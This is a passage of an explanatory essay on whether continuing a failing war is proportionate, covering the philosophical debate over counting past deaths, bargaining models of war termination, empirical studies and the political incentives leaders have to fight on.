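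Redemption can also justify only so much harm. McMahan distinguishes wide proportionality, which governs harm to innocent people, from narrow proportionality, which governs harm to people who have forfeited some of their protection, such as soldiers fighting for an aggressor. He thinks that redeeming the dead may justify some additional harm to those soldiers but has little or no weight against innocent lives. A government also may not force its surviving soldiers to run a significant risk of death to redeem the dead. The verdict on the 500 innocent deaths in the Test Case is therefore roughly the same under this thesis as under the Prospective View.

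McMahan finds this result puzzling, because an aim that justifies killing soldiers normally justifies some unintended civilian deaths as well. Fabre doubts that redemption can justify even killing soldiers. If redemption is by itself a reason for killing, soldiers can become liable to death for something other than a threat to the living, which could allow killing as punishment. If redemption counts only when the original just cause already justifies the killing, it adds nothing to the justification.

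McMahan answers that a new aim can be added to the original cause after a war has begun. A state cannot go to war to protect soldiers who would be safe at home, but once they are fighting, it may kill to protect them. Redeeming deaths already suffered could be added as an aim in a similar way. The comparison doesn't fully answer Fabre's objection, because the soldiers being protected are still alive.

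If the Redemption Thesis is true, its main practical effect may be to make wars harder to justify starting. Each death would provide a new reason to fight on, and fighting on would cause more deaths, so a government's mistake would compound if it had underestimated the harm a war would do. McMahan thinks governments are more likely to underestimate this harm than to overestimate it, partly because the people who decide on war usually risk only their careers. A government should weigh this danger before it starts a war.

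### Rodin's sunk cost dilemma

Rodin tries to accommodate both views. In his example in *Ending War*, a war would be proportionate if it caused no more than 1,000 deaths. After 500 deaths and little or no progress, victory is expected to take 700 more. Rodin thinks that ignoring the first 500 would give a state almost limitless permission to continue a failing war, but the aim is as important as it ever was. Continuing would exceed the limit by 200 deaths, while stopping would mean that 500 people had died for nothing, which is arguably worse.

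He calls this a sunk cost dilemma. Someone in such a dilemma may, or even must, continue with an undertaking that is wrong as a whole, because enough of what makes it wrong has already happened. *The War Trap* distinguishes two variants. Finishing a war that had a just cause reduces the wrong without removing it, while continuing a war that never had one makes the wrong worse, even when continuing is the best option left.

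Rodin and McMahan therefore largely agree about what the state should do in the Test Case, and both think the war as a whole is disproportionate. But McMahan thinks that continuing the war can be fully permissible, while Rodin thinks the state still does wrong by fighting on, even though that is the better option. Rodin also holds that the state should already have met the higher standard of evidence he sets for revised forecasts.

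### Lazar's Discount View

In *Moral Sunk Costs*, Lazar (2018) argues that past deaths count, but less than the Quota View implies. His main example is again a trolley heading towards five people. Pulling a lever gives an even chance that the trolley will stop harmlessly. Otherwise it kills one person on a looped track and comes round again, with a new person on the loop and the same odds. In this example, saving five people is assumed to justify at most one expected death.

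Suppose the first pull kills someone, and the next person on the loop stands to lose only a finger. The Quota View forbids a second pull, although it might save five lives. Moellendorf suggests revising the original limit slightly upwards in such a case. Lazar replies that we can't keep doing this. If the trolley took finger after finger, eventually nobody could believe that the first calculation had been off by that many, yet it would still be absurd to refuse to risk one more finger for five lives.

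If each failed pull kills someone, the Prospective View has the opposite problem, because it allows any number of further pulls, each at the same grave risk and for the same five people. Lazar thinks continuing becomes wrong at some point.

On his Discount View, the reasons for pursuing a goal weaken as failed attempts cause more harm, but they never fall below a certain minimum. He explains this by distinguishing two kinds of reason for saving people. The first is that their well-being is valuable, and this reason keeps its full force, because five lives are worth as much after ten failures as before the first. The second is that they have a moral status that entitles them to respect, and so a claim on our help. Lazar gives four arguments that this claim weakens:

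- Respect: someone who has already killed two people in trying to save the five has shown them respect, and would not wrong them by stopping in the way that refusing to try at all would have done.
- Fairness: the five have had a chance of survival, which the next person on the loop can point out.
- Reciprocity: once five people have died on the loop, a sixth death would mean that others had given up more for the five than the five could ever give in return, since they have only five lives between them.
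- Compensation: those who benefit from a rescue are the natural people to compensate its victims, and the debt grows beyond anything they could pay.

The view also yields plausible results when the details change. If five different people replace the original five after the first failure, the newcomers have a full-strength claim to rescue, because nobody has yet died for them. If a rescuer must choose between a track where three attempts have failed and an identical track where none have, the people on the second track seem to have the stronger claim.

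In another variant, the same person is on the loop every time and suffers severe but temporary pain. Almost everyone would say that the rescuer must eventually stop. This variant supports the Discount View less strongly than the others do, because the Prospective View can explain it too. In *Israel, Hamas, and "Blowback"*, Bazargan-Forward argues that how bad a new harm is for an innocent victim can depend on what that victim has already suffered and on whether we are responsible for that suffering. The new harm is still in the future, so it counts on any view. This matters a good deal in war, because the fighting often returns to the same towns.

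The Discount View also has awkward consequences. Someone who found a stranger hesitating at the lever would have to ask how many times the stranger had already pulled it. Likewise, McMahan's second state would have to count the 1,000 deaths already suffered on behalf of the people it would be fighting for. Lazar replies that history often affects what people may claim, as with promises and property. That makes these consequences less odd, but anyone who finds the example of the second state compelling will still prefer the Prospective View.

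Lazar thinks war is the clearest case for a discount, because wars are about rights and the population a state is defending usually stays much the same. He does not specify the size of the discount, but says it is probably not steep. He adds that deaths should weigh less if they were very improbable when the decision was made. If there had been a tiny chance that 1,000 people were on the loop, and the trolley killed them all, the five would still have most of their claim.

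### Four views on one scale

Tadros (2018) distinguishes four views in *Past Killings and Proportionality in War*, which he calls Quota, Discount, Prospect and Addition. He had earlier persuaded McMahan to give up the Quota View. On the Addition View, past deaths count in favour of continuing and so raise the number of further deaths a state may cause.

Uzan (2020), in *Moral Sunk Costs in War and Self-Defence*, puts all four on one scale. Let OB be the original limit, L the number of deaths so far and x the percentage of those deaths that counts against continuing. The number of further deaths allowed, CB, is then

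CB = OB − (L × x%)

In the Test Case, OB and L are both 1,000. The table applies Uzan's formula, using his sample percentages for Discount and Addition. It also includes Rodin's position, which does not fall on the scale.

| View | Weight of past deaths (x) | Further innocent deaths allowed | Are 500 more permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota (Fabre, Moellendorf) | 100% | 0 | No |
| Discount (Lazar) | Between 0 and 100%, for example 80% | 200 at 80% | Not at 80%, but yes at 50% or less |
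| Prospect (McMahan) | 0% | 1,000 | Yes |
| Addition | Below 0%, for example −20% | 1,200 at −20% | Yes |
| Sunk cost dilemma (Rodin) | No fixed figure | No fixed figure | Yes, if stopping is worse, but the war is wrong either way |

The formula fits Tadros's version of Discount better than Lazar's. If past deaths count at 80%, the allowance falls to zero after 1,250 deaths, and the state must then stop even if one more death would bring victory. Lazar designed his minimum to avoid this result.

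Uzan reads McMahan's Redemption Thesis as a form of Addition and thinks McMahan is too rigid in giving redemption so little weight against innocent lives. After 10,000 deaths, for instance, setting x at −1% would raise the allowance from 10,000 to 10,100, which Uzan finds reasonable. But there has to be some limit. If redeeming each dead soldier justified 100 more civilian deaths, x would be −10,000%, and redeeming 10,000 soldiers would justify a million.

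Uzan answers the worry about endless killing with Lazar's trolley case. Each failed pull of the lever adds one death, but each further death is half as likely as the one before. Someone who keeps pulling until the trolley stops will on average cause one death and save five people, which is just within the assumed limit. The chance of causing 100 or more deaths is about 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>. If each pull has only a 10% chance of success, the average rises to nine deaths, and none of the four views supports starting.

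This calculation is more reassuring about the decision to begin than about the decision to continue. The disagreement is about what the person at the lever may do after 100 failures, when it no longer matters how improbable they were. The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and their odds known. Uzan acknowledges that later battles are almost never simple repeats of earlier ones, and a single misjudgment of the enemy can spoil every forecast in a war.

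Addition has a more serious problem than Uzan acknowledges. If success redeems half of each earlier death, every failure makes success more valuable. After 17 deaths, even a pull with a 10% chance of success would be worth the expected loss. Anyone who started by mistake could then gain a justification by failing often enough.

Uzan thinks the real danger is misuse by leaders who overestimate their chances. Governments can also misuse the Quota View, by declaring at the start that their cause justifies almost any number of deaths. It would also let an aggressor gain from its own losses. Uzan imagines an invasion that puts only soldiers at risk, where the defender may kill at most 10,000 of the invaders. The invader could take the territory by letting 10,000 of its soldiers die, because the defender would not be allowed to kill any more.

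Uzan also thinks a government that has reached its limit must find out why before it decides anything else. Suppose it expected winning to cause 10,000 deaths, but it has now caused that many and achieved only a tenth of its aim. If this was pure bad luck, achieving the rest should cause about 9,000 more deaths, and the Prospective View may allow them. If the plan was bad and the war continues at the same rate, achieving the rest will cause 90,000 more, and every view except an extreme form of Addition requires the government to stop. In most real wars, the decision will probably depend more on what this investigation finds than on the choice between the four views. McMahan removed the need for it in the Test Case by stipulating that the leaders understand their mistake and that the new forecast is reliable.

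### Setting the limit, and wars that cost less than expected

So far we have taken the limit of 1,000 as given. Moellendorf (2023), in *Two Conceptions of the Proportionality Budget for Jus Ex Bello*, distinguishes two ways of setting it. On the impersonal conception, we add up the good and the bad that the war would do, whoever experiences them, and the limit is the point where they balance. On the personal conception, the limit comes from a principle we could justify to the people who might suffer and die in the war. Moellendorf argues that the personal conception allows less harm, both at the start and when a state is deciding whether to continue.

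This gives defenders of a strict limit an argument they had lacked. Lazar had complained that both the Quota and Prospective Views rested only on intuitions about cases. It is hard to tell the next 500 victims that they must die because an earlier forecast was wrong. But the people the war would save can ask for a justification too, and the 1,000 earlier deaths are not an obvious reason to abandon them.

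A war can also cause fewer deaths than its limit allows. Moellendorf imagines a war that is about half over and has caused only 20% of the deaths its cause could justify, with no reason to expect the second half to be harder. If the limit is 1,000 deaths, the state has caused 200 and can expect to cause about 200 more. The Quota View seems to allow up to 800 deaths in the second half, and the Prospective View could allow up to 1,000 if a half-finished war has achieved nothing and the whole value of the cause is still at stake.

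To solve this, Moellendorf applies the necessity requirement to how the state fights. If the state can finish the war with about 200 more deaths, choosing a strategy that causes 800 would kill about 600 people unnecessarily, even though the total would still be proportionate. Having killed fewer people than its cause could justify does not entitle a state to kill more than necessary. Moellendorf traces the idea to the seventeenth-century jurist Samuel Pufendorf, who held that humanity forbids inflicting more suffering on an enemy than is needed to defend one's rights and secure them for the future.

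## Estimating what more fighting would bring

A government needs to forecast the remaining fighting to judge whether continuing a war is proportionate and likely to succeed. Much of its evidence comes from the war itself, since every battle and offer can reveal something about the enemy. Political scientists have built a theory of war termination on this idea. If two sides are fighting because they disagree about who is stronger, the fighting should narrow the disagreement until both prefer some deal to another battle.

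### A worked example

In the earlier example, the province is worth 100 and finishing the war would cost each side another 10. Suppose side A is strong, meaning it would win the war, or any single battle, with probability 0.7. B does not know this, and believes that A is strong with probability only 0.2 and weak with probability 0.8. If A were weak, it would win the war, or any single battle, with probability 0.4.

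B therefore puts A's chance of winning the war at 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.46. Fighting on is worth 54 − 10 = 44 to B and 60 to A. Together they would need at least 104 to stop fighting, but the province is worth only 100, so no deal would satisfy both.

Now A wins a battle. A strong army wins more often than a weak one, so B should raise its probability that A is strong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

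(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.14 / 0.46 ≈ 0.30

B now needs about 41 to settle, which is still slightly more than A will give up. If A wins again, B needs only about 37, and any division that gives A between 60 and 63 is better for both sides than fighting on.

| Battles A has won | B's probability that A is strong | B's estimate of A's chance of winning the war | B needs | A needs | Total |
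|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 44 | 60 | 104 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 41 | 60 | 101 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 37 | 60 | 97 |

Even after two defeats, B thinks A is more likely to be weak than strong, but a deal is already possible. A deal exists whenever the two sides' estimates of A's chance of winning differ by no more than their combined costs as a fraction of the prize. Those costs are 0.2 here and A's own estimate is 0.7, so B's estimate has to rise only to 0.5.

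In the example, battles change only what B believes, but in a real war they also change the balance of strength. Suppose each victory raises A's chance of winning the war by 0.05, whether A is strong or weak. After two victories, A needs 70 and B needs about 27. A deal is still possible, but B would have to give up ten more than before, so A has a reason to try for one more victory before signing.

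The costs of fighting also mount, but a deal depends on the costs still to come. If the two battles brought the end of the war closer, so that finishing it would cost each side only 8, A would need 62 and B about 39. Those add up to 101, so no deal is possible any longer, even though B has learned just as much. If finishing the war would instead cost each side more, at 15, a deal would have existed before the first battle.

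### Adding offers to the battles

A could try to spare both sides the two battles by announcing that it is strong, but B would have no reason to believe this, because a weak A would announce the same thing. Most early formal models of war treated it as what happens after bargaining has failed, so they did little to explain how the two sides might solve this problem once fighting had begun. In *Bargaining and War* (2000), Harrison Wagner objected that real combatants go on bargaining while they fight. *Wagner*, a set of student notes on Wikisum, quotes his comparison of limited fighting to an experiment in which states test rival hypotheses about how a war to the finish would go.

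Darren Filson and Suzanne Werner (2002) then built a model in which battles use up each side's limited resources, so fighting changes the balance of power as well as beliefs about it. The less informed side makes all the offers. It starts low, hoping that a weak enemy will accept, and offers more if the enemy refuses, a strategy economists call screening. In the worked example, B could offer A 35. A weak A expects only 30 from fighting and might accept, while a strong A would refuse. B would learn at once from the refusal that A is strong, which might otherwise take many battles, and would then settle for as little as 20. But a weak A may also refuse if it expects a refusal to bring an offer of 60.

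*The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (Slantchev, 2003) models a war in which two sides fight over a row of military objectives, one battle at a time. The sides take turns to propose a division of the prize before each battle, and a side that takes every objective wins the whole prize. If both know the odds of each battle, they settle immediately, however unpredictable the battles are. They may fight if one side does not know how strong the other is.

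That side can learn from battles and from the enemy's offers and refusals. A weak army cannot fake a string of victories, but luck may decide any one battle. Offers and refusals are deliberate, so they can reveal more than a battle does, but the enemy can also use them to deceive. Slantchev's principle of convergence holds that fighting stops providing useful information once the two sides roughly agree on how likely each outcome is. They can then settle without agreeing on who would win, so a government can accept terms without believing it is going to lose. It can even gain by starting a war that it expects to lose, if the enemy overrates it and will make concessions to end the fighting early.

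Slantchev (2006) corrected an error in the original proof and kept its conclusions, but found that a moderately strong enemy will often imitate a very strong one. In the correction's numerical example, the uninformed side thinks there is a 0.10 probability that it faces a very strong enemy, against which it would win only 15% of battles, rather than a moderately strong one, against which it would win 75%. One victory lowers that probability to 0.02, and one defeat raises it to 0.27. The enemy's proposals can reveal less than a battle does. When the uninformed side holds six of the ten objectives, a moderately strong enemy expects the equivalent of 56% of the prize if it demands everything, as a very strong one would, and 26% if it proposes something acceptable. It therefore demands everything, and the demand reveals nothing about its strength. The uninformed side's next offer does reveal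 it, because a moderately strong enemy accepts and a very strong one refuses. Slantchev therefore still concludes that bargaining reveals more than battles do.

Robert Powell's *Bargaining and Learning While Fighting* (2004) separates uncertainty about how costly the enemy finds the war from uncertainty about how strong the enemy is. *Long Wars* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2023) describes his result for strength, which is that if the uninformed side is confident enough that its enemy is weak, there is some chance of at least one battle, however intensely the two sides bargain beforehand. The enemy's costs affect only what it will accept, but its strength also affects what the uninformed side could gain by fighting on, which gives that side a reason to hold back a generous offer.

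### Why learning can take years

In the worked example, a strong A has only a 49% chance of winning both of the first two battles. One defeat cancels slightly more than one victory in B's calculation, so mixed results can keep B unsure for a long time. The chance that A's record makes a deal possible is about 70% within four battles and 80% within six. Luck can also mislead B. A weak A has a 16% chance of winning both of the first two battles, and B might then concede more than 60 to an army that could expect only 30 from fighting on.

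Some kinds of fighting produce fewer clear results than others. *Rebel Strategies and the Prospects for Peace* (Qiu 2022) presents a model which assumes that conventional fighting is more likely to be decisive than the alternatives open to rebels. If that is right, a government fighting guerrillas may go years without a battle from which it can learn much about what more fighting would bring.

Frequent offers might shorten a war even when battles are an unreliable guide to the enemy's strength. In economics, the Coase conjecture concerns a seller who cannot commit to keeping a price high. Buyers expect a price cut soon, so they wait, and the seller has to cut the price almost at once. By the same reasoning, a government that cannot commit to a low offer should quickly raise it to something even a strong enemy would accept, and the war should be short. In a 2013 paper, Fearon argued that this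 would happen if the sides could bind themselves to a deal and no fixed battles delayed the next offer.

Baliga and Sjöström show that it need not happen. Unlike a buyer and a seller, both sides in a war can choose to fight to the finish. A strong enemy will not accept less than it expects from doing so. A government that is fairly sure its enemy is weak will not concede that much, because it expects to do better by fighting. A weak enemy can hold out, hoping the government will mistake it for a strong one. The condition for a long war is that what the strong enemy and the government each expect from fighting adds up to more than the prize, as it does for A and B at the start of the worked example, where together they need 104.

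An invented example shows how long this can take. A government and rebels are fighting over a country, and the war destroys a fifth of the country's value while it lasts, leaving each side with two fifths. The government and strong rebels would each collapse at a rate of 0.1 a year, and weak rebels at a rate of 0.4. The government is initially 80% sure that the rebels are weak, and both sides discount the future at 5% a year. Baliga and Sjöström's formula then gives a probability of at least 0.45 that a war against strong rebels lasts two years or more, even if the government can make a new offer every minute. This holds in every equilibrium, meaning every pair of strategies in which neither side would gain by changing only its own.

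In the particular equilibrium they construct, the government makes no serious offer for more than ten years. By then, the rebels' survival has lowered the government's confidence that they are weak from 80% to about 14%. If the rebels are strong, the war has only a 12% chance of lasting that long without one side collapsing.

The model also suggests that outside help for rebels can lengthen a war. Air-defence weapons that only a strong rebel army knows how to use would lead such an army to demand better terms, and would make the war longer. Modest help for weak rebels can also prolong the war, because the government then takes longer to find out whether its enemy is strong or weak. Massive help for weak rebels can shorten it, since the government would gain little by finding out.

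A new ally also makes old evidence less useful, because earlier battles did not involve the ally's forces. Suppose B gains an ally after losing twice. If A thinks the ally lowers A's chance of winning by 0.05 and B thinks the drop is 0.15, then A needs 55 and B needs 52. The two sides can no longer make the deal that was possible the day before, and they have to start learning again.

Battles may also give information about something other than the issue dividing the two sides. Spaniel (2018), in *Slow to Learn*, considers a state that does not know how much its enemy wants to conquer it. When the two sides bargain while fighting, their beliefs do not converge in the usual way. Spaniel's example is the Taliban in 2001. Between the 11 September attacks and the invasion of Afghanistan, the United States tried to reach a settlement that would have kept the Taliban in power, but talks alone could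 not resolve the Taliban's doubts.

### Evidence from real wars

Ramsay (2008), in *Settling It on the Field*, tested several of these ideas with US Army data on 379 battles between 35 pairs of opponents, from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 to Israel's war in Lebanon in 1982. Ramsay asked whether each battle was the last between that pair, and about one in eleven was.

Ramsay used the number of days the two sides had spent in battle to measure how much information they had received, and this number helped to predict which battle would be the last. Surprising victories had no statistically significant effect, and neither did a gap between the two sides' casualty rates. With each extra net victory for the side that started the war, the chance that a given battle would be the last fell by about one percentage point. That side may have been taking its victories as proof that it had been right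 to attack.

The data have serious gaps. They contain no naval battles, so their coverage of the Russo-Japanese War ends at Mukden, before the destruction of the Russian fleet at Tsushima. They mostly concern Western powers and Israel. Ramsay also found no effect of earlier negotiations or mediation, but calls the measure of diplomacy poor. The study therefore cannot settle Slantchev's claim that offers reveal more than battles.

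Alex Weisiger's *Learning from the Battlefield* (2016) covers every interstate war in the Correlates of War project, a standard academic list, and uses new data on when each country's battle deaths occurred. Settlement is more likely after more extensive fighting, but not after a short spike in intensity. Countries are more likely to make concessions when their battlefield results have worsened.

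These findings fit the learning theory, but exhaustion could explain some of them. Long fighting uses up soldiers and money, which could push a government towards peace even if it had learned nothing about the enemy. The result on spikes is some evidence that exhaustion isn't the whole explanation, because a sudden rise in deaths uses up soldiers too. Weisiger also finds that part of the learning happens through changes of leader, especially in autocracies. Leaders with no political ties to whoever was in power when the war began are more likely to take over when it is going badly, and more likely to end it.

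Learning may explain short wars better than long ones. In *Logics of War* (2013), which combines statistics on two centuries of interstate wars with nine case studies, Weisiger finds that events usually correct a leader's hopes of an easy victory quickly and with fairly few casualties. If so, a war that has lasted years probably has another cause, such as a commitment problem. Fearon points out a difficulty with that explanation in *Fighting Rather than Bargaining*. If commitment were the only problem, a war would end only when one side won or when something such as outside enforcement made a deal reliable. Yet perhaps a third of civil wars end in negotiated settlements.

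Fearon and Jin (2021), in *Armed Conflict Bargaining*, find that when one side's strength is private information, a war can last quite long under reasonable assumptions, even with frequent offers. In their model, the chance of a settlement starts high, falls as the war continues and later rises again. A government that has missed the early chance should therefore not assume that each further month brings a deal closer. It also should not assume that the enemy's ignorance is what prevents a deal. If both armies have fought each other for years and neither side expects the front to move much, another offensive is unlikely to teach either of them anything that would make a deal possible.

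### How armies measure progress

In the models, everyone can see who won each battle. Real governments often see only reports and have to decide which numbers to follow. Scott Gartner's *Strategic Assessment in War* (1997) argues that military and political organisations rely on a few leading indicators and reconsider their strategy when those indicators change rapidly. Different organisations follow different indicators, so they can disagree about how the same war is going. Ramsay also cites Gartner for the idea that organisations review their strategies after high-profile events. Weisiger's finding on spikes suggests that such a review may change how a government fights without bringing it closer to stopping.

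The best-known misleading indicator is the body count. American commanders in Vietnam counted enemy dead because they hoped to kill soldiers faster than the other side could replace them. The count was a poor guide even to whether they were doing so, because officers had reasons to report high figures, some of the dead were civilians, and North Vietnam could keep sending men south.

An indicator is useful only if it would look different when the war was going badly. Suppose a strong army reports a high body count after 90% of its battles, and a weak army after 85%. Ten such reports in a row are about as informative as one victory in the worked example. They should raise a reader's probability that the army is strong from 20% to about 31%, but a reader who mistook them for ten victories would raise it to more than 98%.

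This calculation assumes the reports are independent. If all ten came from officers who exaggerated in the same way, even 31% would be too high. A government can get better evidence by tracking things that are hard for the enemy to hide and hard for the government's own officers to inflate, such as whether its forces can hold captured ground after most of them move on. It can also ask a separate agency to collect the figures.

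The models usually assume that a side knows its own strength. Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, three Caltech researchers, point out that states choose how much to spend on learning theirs. A government that has never tested its reserves or its ammunition supply may be as unsure of its own army's strength as its enemy is. In that case, both sides in the worked example would start out uninformed.

### The estimates a reviewer should demand

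Anyone reviewing a decision to fight on should first ask the planners for the probability of achieving a particular aim by a particular date. A reviewer can later check a forecast such as a 40% chance of retaking a named city by June, especially if the planners also say what they expect to see by March if they are right. "We are making progress" is too vague to check. The reviewer should also compare the planners' previous forecasts with what happened, and ask why the enemy is still fighting. The enemy may be bluffing or misinformed, but it may also know something about its own strength that the planners don't. If it has refused offers that a weak opponent would have accepted, the planners should lower their estimate.

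The planners should also estimate how many more people would die, counting separately those who have done nothing to forfeit their protection, since their deaths are the hardest to justify. The estimate should include outcomes in which the plan fails. Suppose a new offensive has a 60% chance of ending the war within three months, with 500 further deaths, and a 40% chance of bogging down for a year, with 3,000. The most likely toll is 500, but the expected toll is 0.6 × 500 + 0.4 × 3,000 = 1,500. A government that approves the offensive based on the most likely toll underestimates the expected toll by two thirds.

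The last estimate is of the terms the government could get now and those it might get after more fighting. In Slantchev's model, terms tend to get worse for the less informed side as a war goes on, because weak enemies settle early and the ones still fighting are strong. That is a reason to doubt a plan that assumes a better offer later. The enemy may read an offer made to test its terms as a sign of weakness, but without some estimate of what the enemy would accept now, the government cannot tell what it would gain by waiting.

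Suppose a government could settle today on terms it values at 40. It thinks that if it fights for another month, the enemy is equally likely to concede 50 or only 35, which averages 42.5. If the month's fighting costs 5 in money and equipment, waiting is worth 37.5, and the government should settle now. Even leaving deaths out of the calculation, it would need at least a two-thirds chance of the better terms to make waiting worthwhile. If the fighting took lives but cost no money or equipment, waiting would improve the expected terms by 2.5. The deaths would have to be proportionate to that improvement alone, since the government could get the other 40 without them.

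## Guarding the decision against bias and self-interest

The leaders who receive these estimates are usually the ones who ordered the war. They may misread the estimates because they want to have been right. They may also read them correctly and fight on anyway, because they would lose their jobs or their lives if they stopped. Better forecasts might help leaders who misread the odds, but they do little about leaders who understand the odds and still prefer to take the risk.

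### Escalation of commitment

Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because of what one has already put in. In the best-known experiment on it, reported in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), the psychologist Barry Staw asked 240 business students to imagine running the finances of a company whose income was falling. The company could put extra money into developing only one of two product lines, consumer or industrial. Some students chose the line themselves and wrote a short justification, while others read that someone else had chosen. In each group, some then learned that over the next five years the chosen line had recovered while the other kept losing money, and the rest learned the reverse. Finally, each student divided another $20 million between the two lines.

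Students who learned that the chosen line was failing gave it far more money if they had picked it themselves than if someone else had. Both groups had the same figures, so the line's prospects cannot explain the difference. The usual explanation is self-justification, meaning that people invest more to defend their first investment as the right one.

Later attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, put people in charge of a failing choice and saw no escalation. Some participants cut the failing division's money, and others split the funds about equally. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, gave Staw's scenario to 365 Polish speakers, who put more money into whichever line was doing better, though performance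 accounted for only 1.6% of the variation in how they split it. Whether participants had made the first choice themselves had no detectable effect, even though the sample was large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a fairly small one, about a quarter of a standard deviation. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, reports partial support for Staw.

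The Polish study left out the written justification, so its participants may have been less attached to their choice. A president who has defended a war in public for two years is presumably more attached to it than a student is to a product line. But we can only guess how much that attachment would strengthen the effect, and the experiments do not establish that responsibility reliably makes people escalate.

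### The dollar auction

Two sides can also escalate without any attachment to their past choices. *The Dollar Auction game*, by the economist Martin Shubik (1971), describes an auction in which the highest bidder wins a dollar, but the second-highest bidder also has to pay their bid. Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) explains why the bids keep rising. Suppose A and B take turns raising the bid by 5 cents, and A has bid 20 cents and B 25. The table shows some of their later decisions.

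| Who decides | Current bids | Result of quitting | New bid | Result if the other then quits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A 20¢, B 25¢ | Loses 20¢ | 30¢ | Gains 70¢ |
| B | A 30¢, B 25¢ | Loses 25¢ | 35¢ | Gains 65¢ |
| A | A 50¢, B 55¢ | Loses 50¢ | 60¢ | Gains 40¢ |
| A | A 90¢, B 95¢ | Loses 90¢ | $1.00 | Breaks even |
| B | A $1.00, B 95¢ | Loses 95¢ | $1.05 | Loses 5¢ |
| A | A $2.00, B $2.05 | Loses $2.00 | $2.10 | Loses $1.10 |

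Each new bid adds 10 cents to what the bidder will have to pay and may win a dollar, so it is worth making whenever the other bidder is more than 10% likely to give up next. This is true whether the bidding has reached 20 cents or $2. By the last row, the two bidders together owe the auctioneer more than $4 for a single dollar. Shubik wrote that total payments of three to five dollars were not uncommon.

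Both bidders ignore sunk costs and count only the money they have still to pay, just as someone following the Prospective View counts only the deaths still to come. A government could make every decision this way and still sacrifice more for a province than it is worth, if it keeps overestimating the chance that the enemy is about to quit.

Perfectly rational bidders would not make this mistake on average. *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction* (Ødegaard and Zheng, 2017) proves that in equilibrium the auctioneer never expects to collect more than the dollar is worth, contrary to Shubik's conjecture. Shubik's evidence came largely from parties, and he recommended playing when spirits were high and guests were not inclined to calculate. So the auction is better evidence that people who each seem to be reasoning sensibly can escalate than that escalation is inevitable. The bidders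 can also agree to stop and share the dollar, as two combatants can settle.

### Leaders who have nothing more to lose

A leader's interests can differ from the country's. A leader who is losing a war may try a long shot because only a victory would save his position, which political scientists call "gambling for resurrection". Downs and Rocke (1994) analysed the problem formally in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*.

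Suppose we score a war's outcome for the country from 0 to 100, and the leader will lose office if the score is below 50. The enemy offers a settlement worth 40. The alternative is an offensive with a 20% chance of a victory worth 90 and an 80% chance of a rout worth 10. The offensive is worth 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 10 = 26 to the country, so the country should settle. But the leader is certain to lose office if he settles, and he has a 20% chance of keeping it if he attacks. A rout would be a catastrophe for everyone else, but it would leave him no worse off than the settlement would.

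In Downs and Rocke's model, the leader knows things about the war that voters do not, and their attempts to control him encourage some kinds of leader to take risks. Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, show that leaders may gamble even when they and their supporters have the same information, if the supporters cannot commit to keeping a leader who loses.

In a simple version of their model, a leader needs the backing of more than half of 200 people, and each person backs the leader with a probability equal to the country's share of whatever is in dispute. If the country gets 40%, the leader has less than a 1% chance of keeping a majority. A strategy equally likely to yield 30% or 50% gives the country the same share on average but raises the leader's chance to about 24%. A leader whose country's share is already comfortably above half avoids risk instead.

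The political scientist Hein Goemans argued in *War and Punishment* (2000) that this temptation depends on the type of government. He expected democracies and dictatorships to back out of losing wars, and regimes between the two to fight on. *How the War in Ukraine Might End* (Gessen 2022) describes his reasoning and his data, which cover every leader of a country at war between 1816 and 1995. Defeated democratic leaders lose an election and retire safely. Dictators can use repression to survive a defeat, as Saddam Hussein did by killing his critics after the Gulf War of 1991. Leaders in between have made enemies by repressing people but cannot silence them all, so even a modest defeat may mean exile or death.

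A mild punishment is not enough to make a democratic leader settle. In the example above, a president who would only lose the next election should still prefer fighting on, which gives a 20% chance of winning it, to settling, which gives none. For Goemans's prediction to hold, a democratic leader must stand to lose something in a rout that a moderate settlement would preserve, such as a respectable place in history or the party's future.

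Goemans's main case is Germany in the First World War. By November 1914 its leaders had concluded that they could not defeat their enemies while the alliance against them held, yet they fought for another four years. Goemans and Fey trace this to domestic politics. The Socialists had become the largest party in parliament. The landowners, industrialists and officials who dominated the state refused to satisfy workers with political reform and hoped to reward them instead with the spoils of war, including conquered land for settlement and enemy payments that would keep taxes down. A peace without such gains risked revolution.

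In December 1916 the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, demanded full reparation and guarantees that included ending the power of the Prussian military caste. On 9 January 1917 Germany's leaders decided on unrestricted submarine warfare, which they hoped would force Britain to make peace. They knew it would probably bring the United States into the war, and it did. Lloyd George had also known about the submarine threat when he set his terms. Britain's leaders expected to win, and they could also keep workers' support by extending the vote, as they did in 1918 with a law that more than doubled the electorate.

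This fits the theory well, but it is one case, and Goemans and Fey admit that such models are hard to test statistically because a researcher has to know what each leader expected. Two other facts complicate the explanation. The encyclopedia 1914-1918-online describes a German leadership in which the military, the government, parliament and the Kaiser competed for control, and even moderates did not rule out taking territory. Some of them may have wanted the land for its own sake. Fighting on was also less hopeless than it sounds, because the conclusion of November 1914 left open the hope of breaking up the enemy alliance, and Russia did leave the war in 1918.

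A leader's stake also depends on who started the war. Croco (2011), in *The Decider's Dilemma*, calls leaders culpable if they were in power when the war began, or if they took over during it and have a political connection to a culpable predecessor. She finds that people at home punish leaders for losing only if they are culpable. A leader who is not culpable can therefore accept defeat at less personal risk than the leader who started the war. This may partly explain Weisiger's finding that leaders without ties to the government that began a war are more likely to end it.

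Croco also finds that culpable leaders are more likely to get favourable results. Fear of punishment may make them fight harder, in which case their persistence sometimes succeeds. Another possible explanation is that leaders tend to start wars they expect to win, while newcomers often inherit wars that are already going badly. Either way, we can't infer from a favourable result how many people died to get it.

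### What the public rewards

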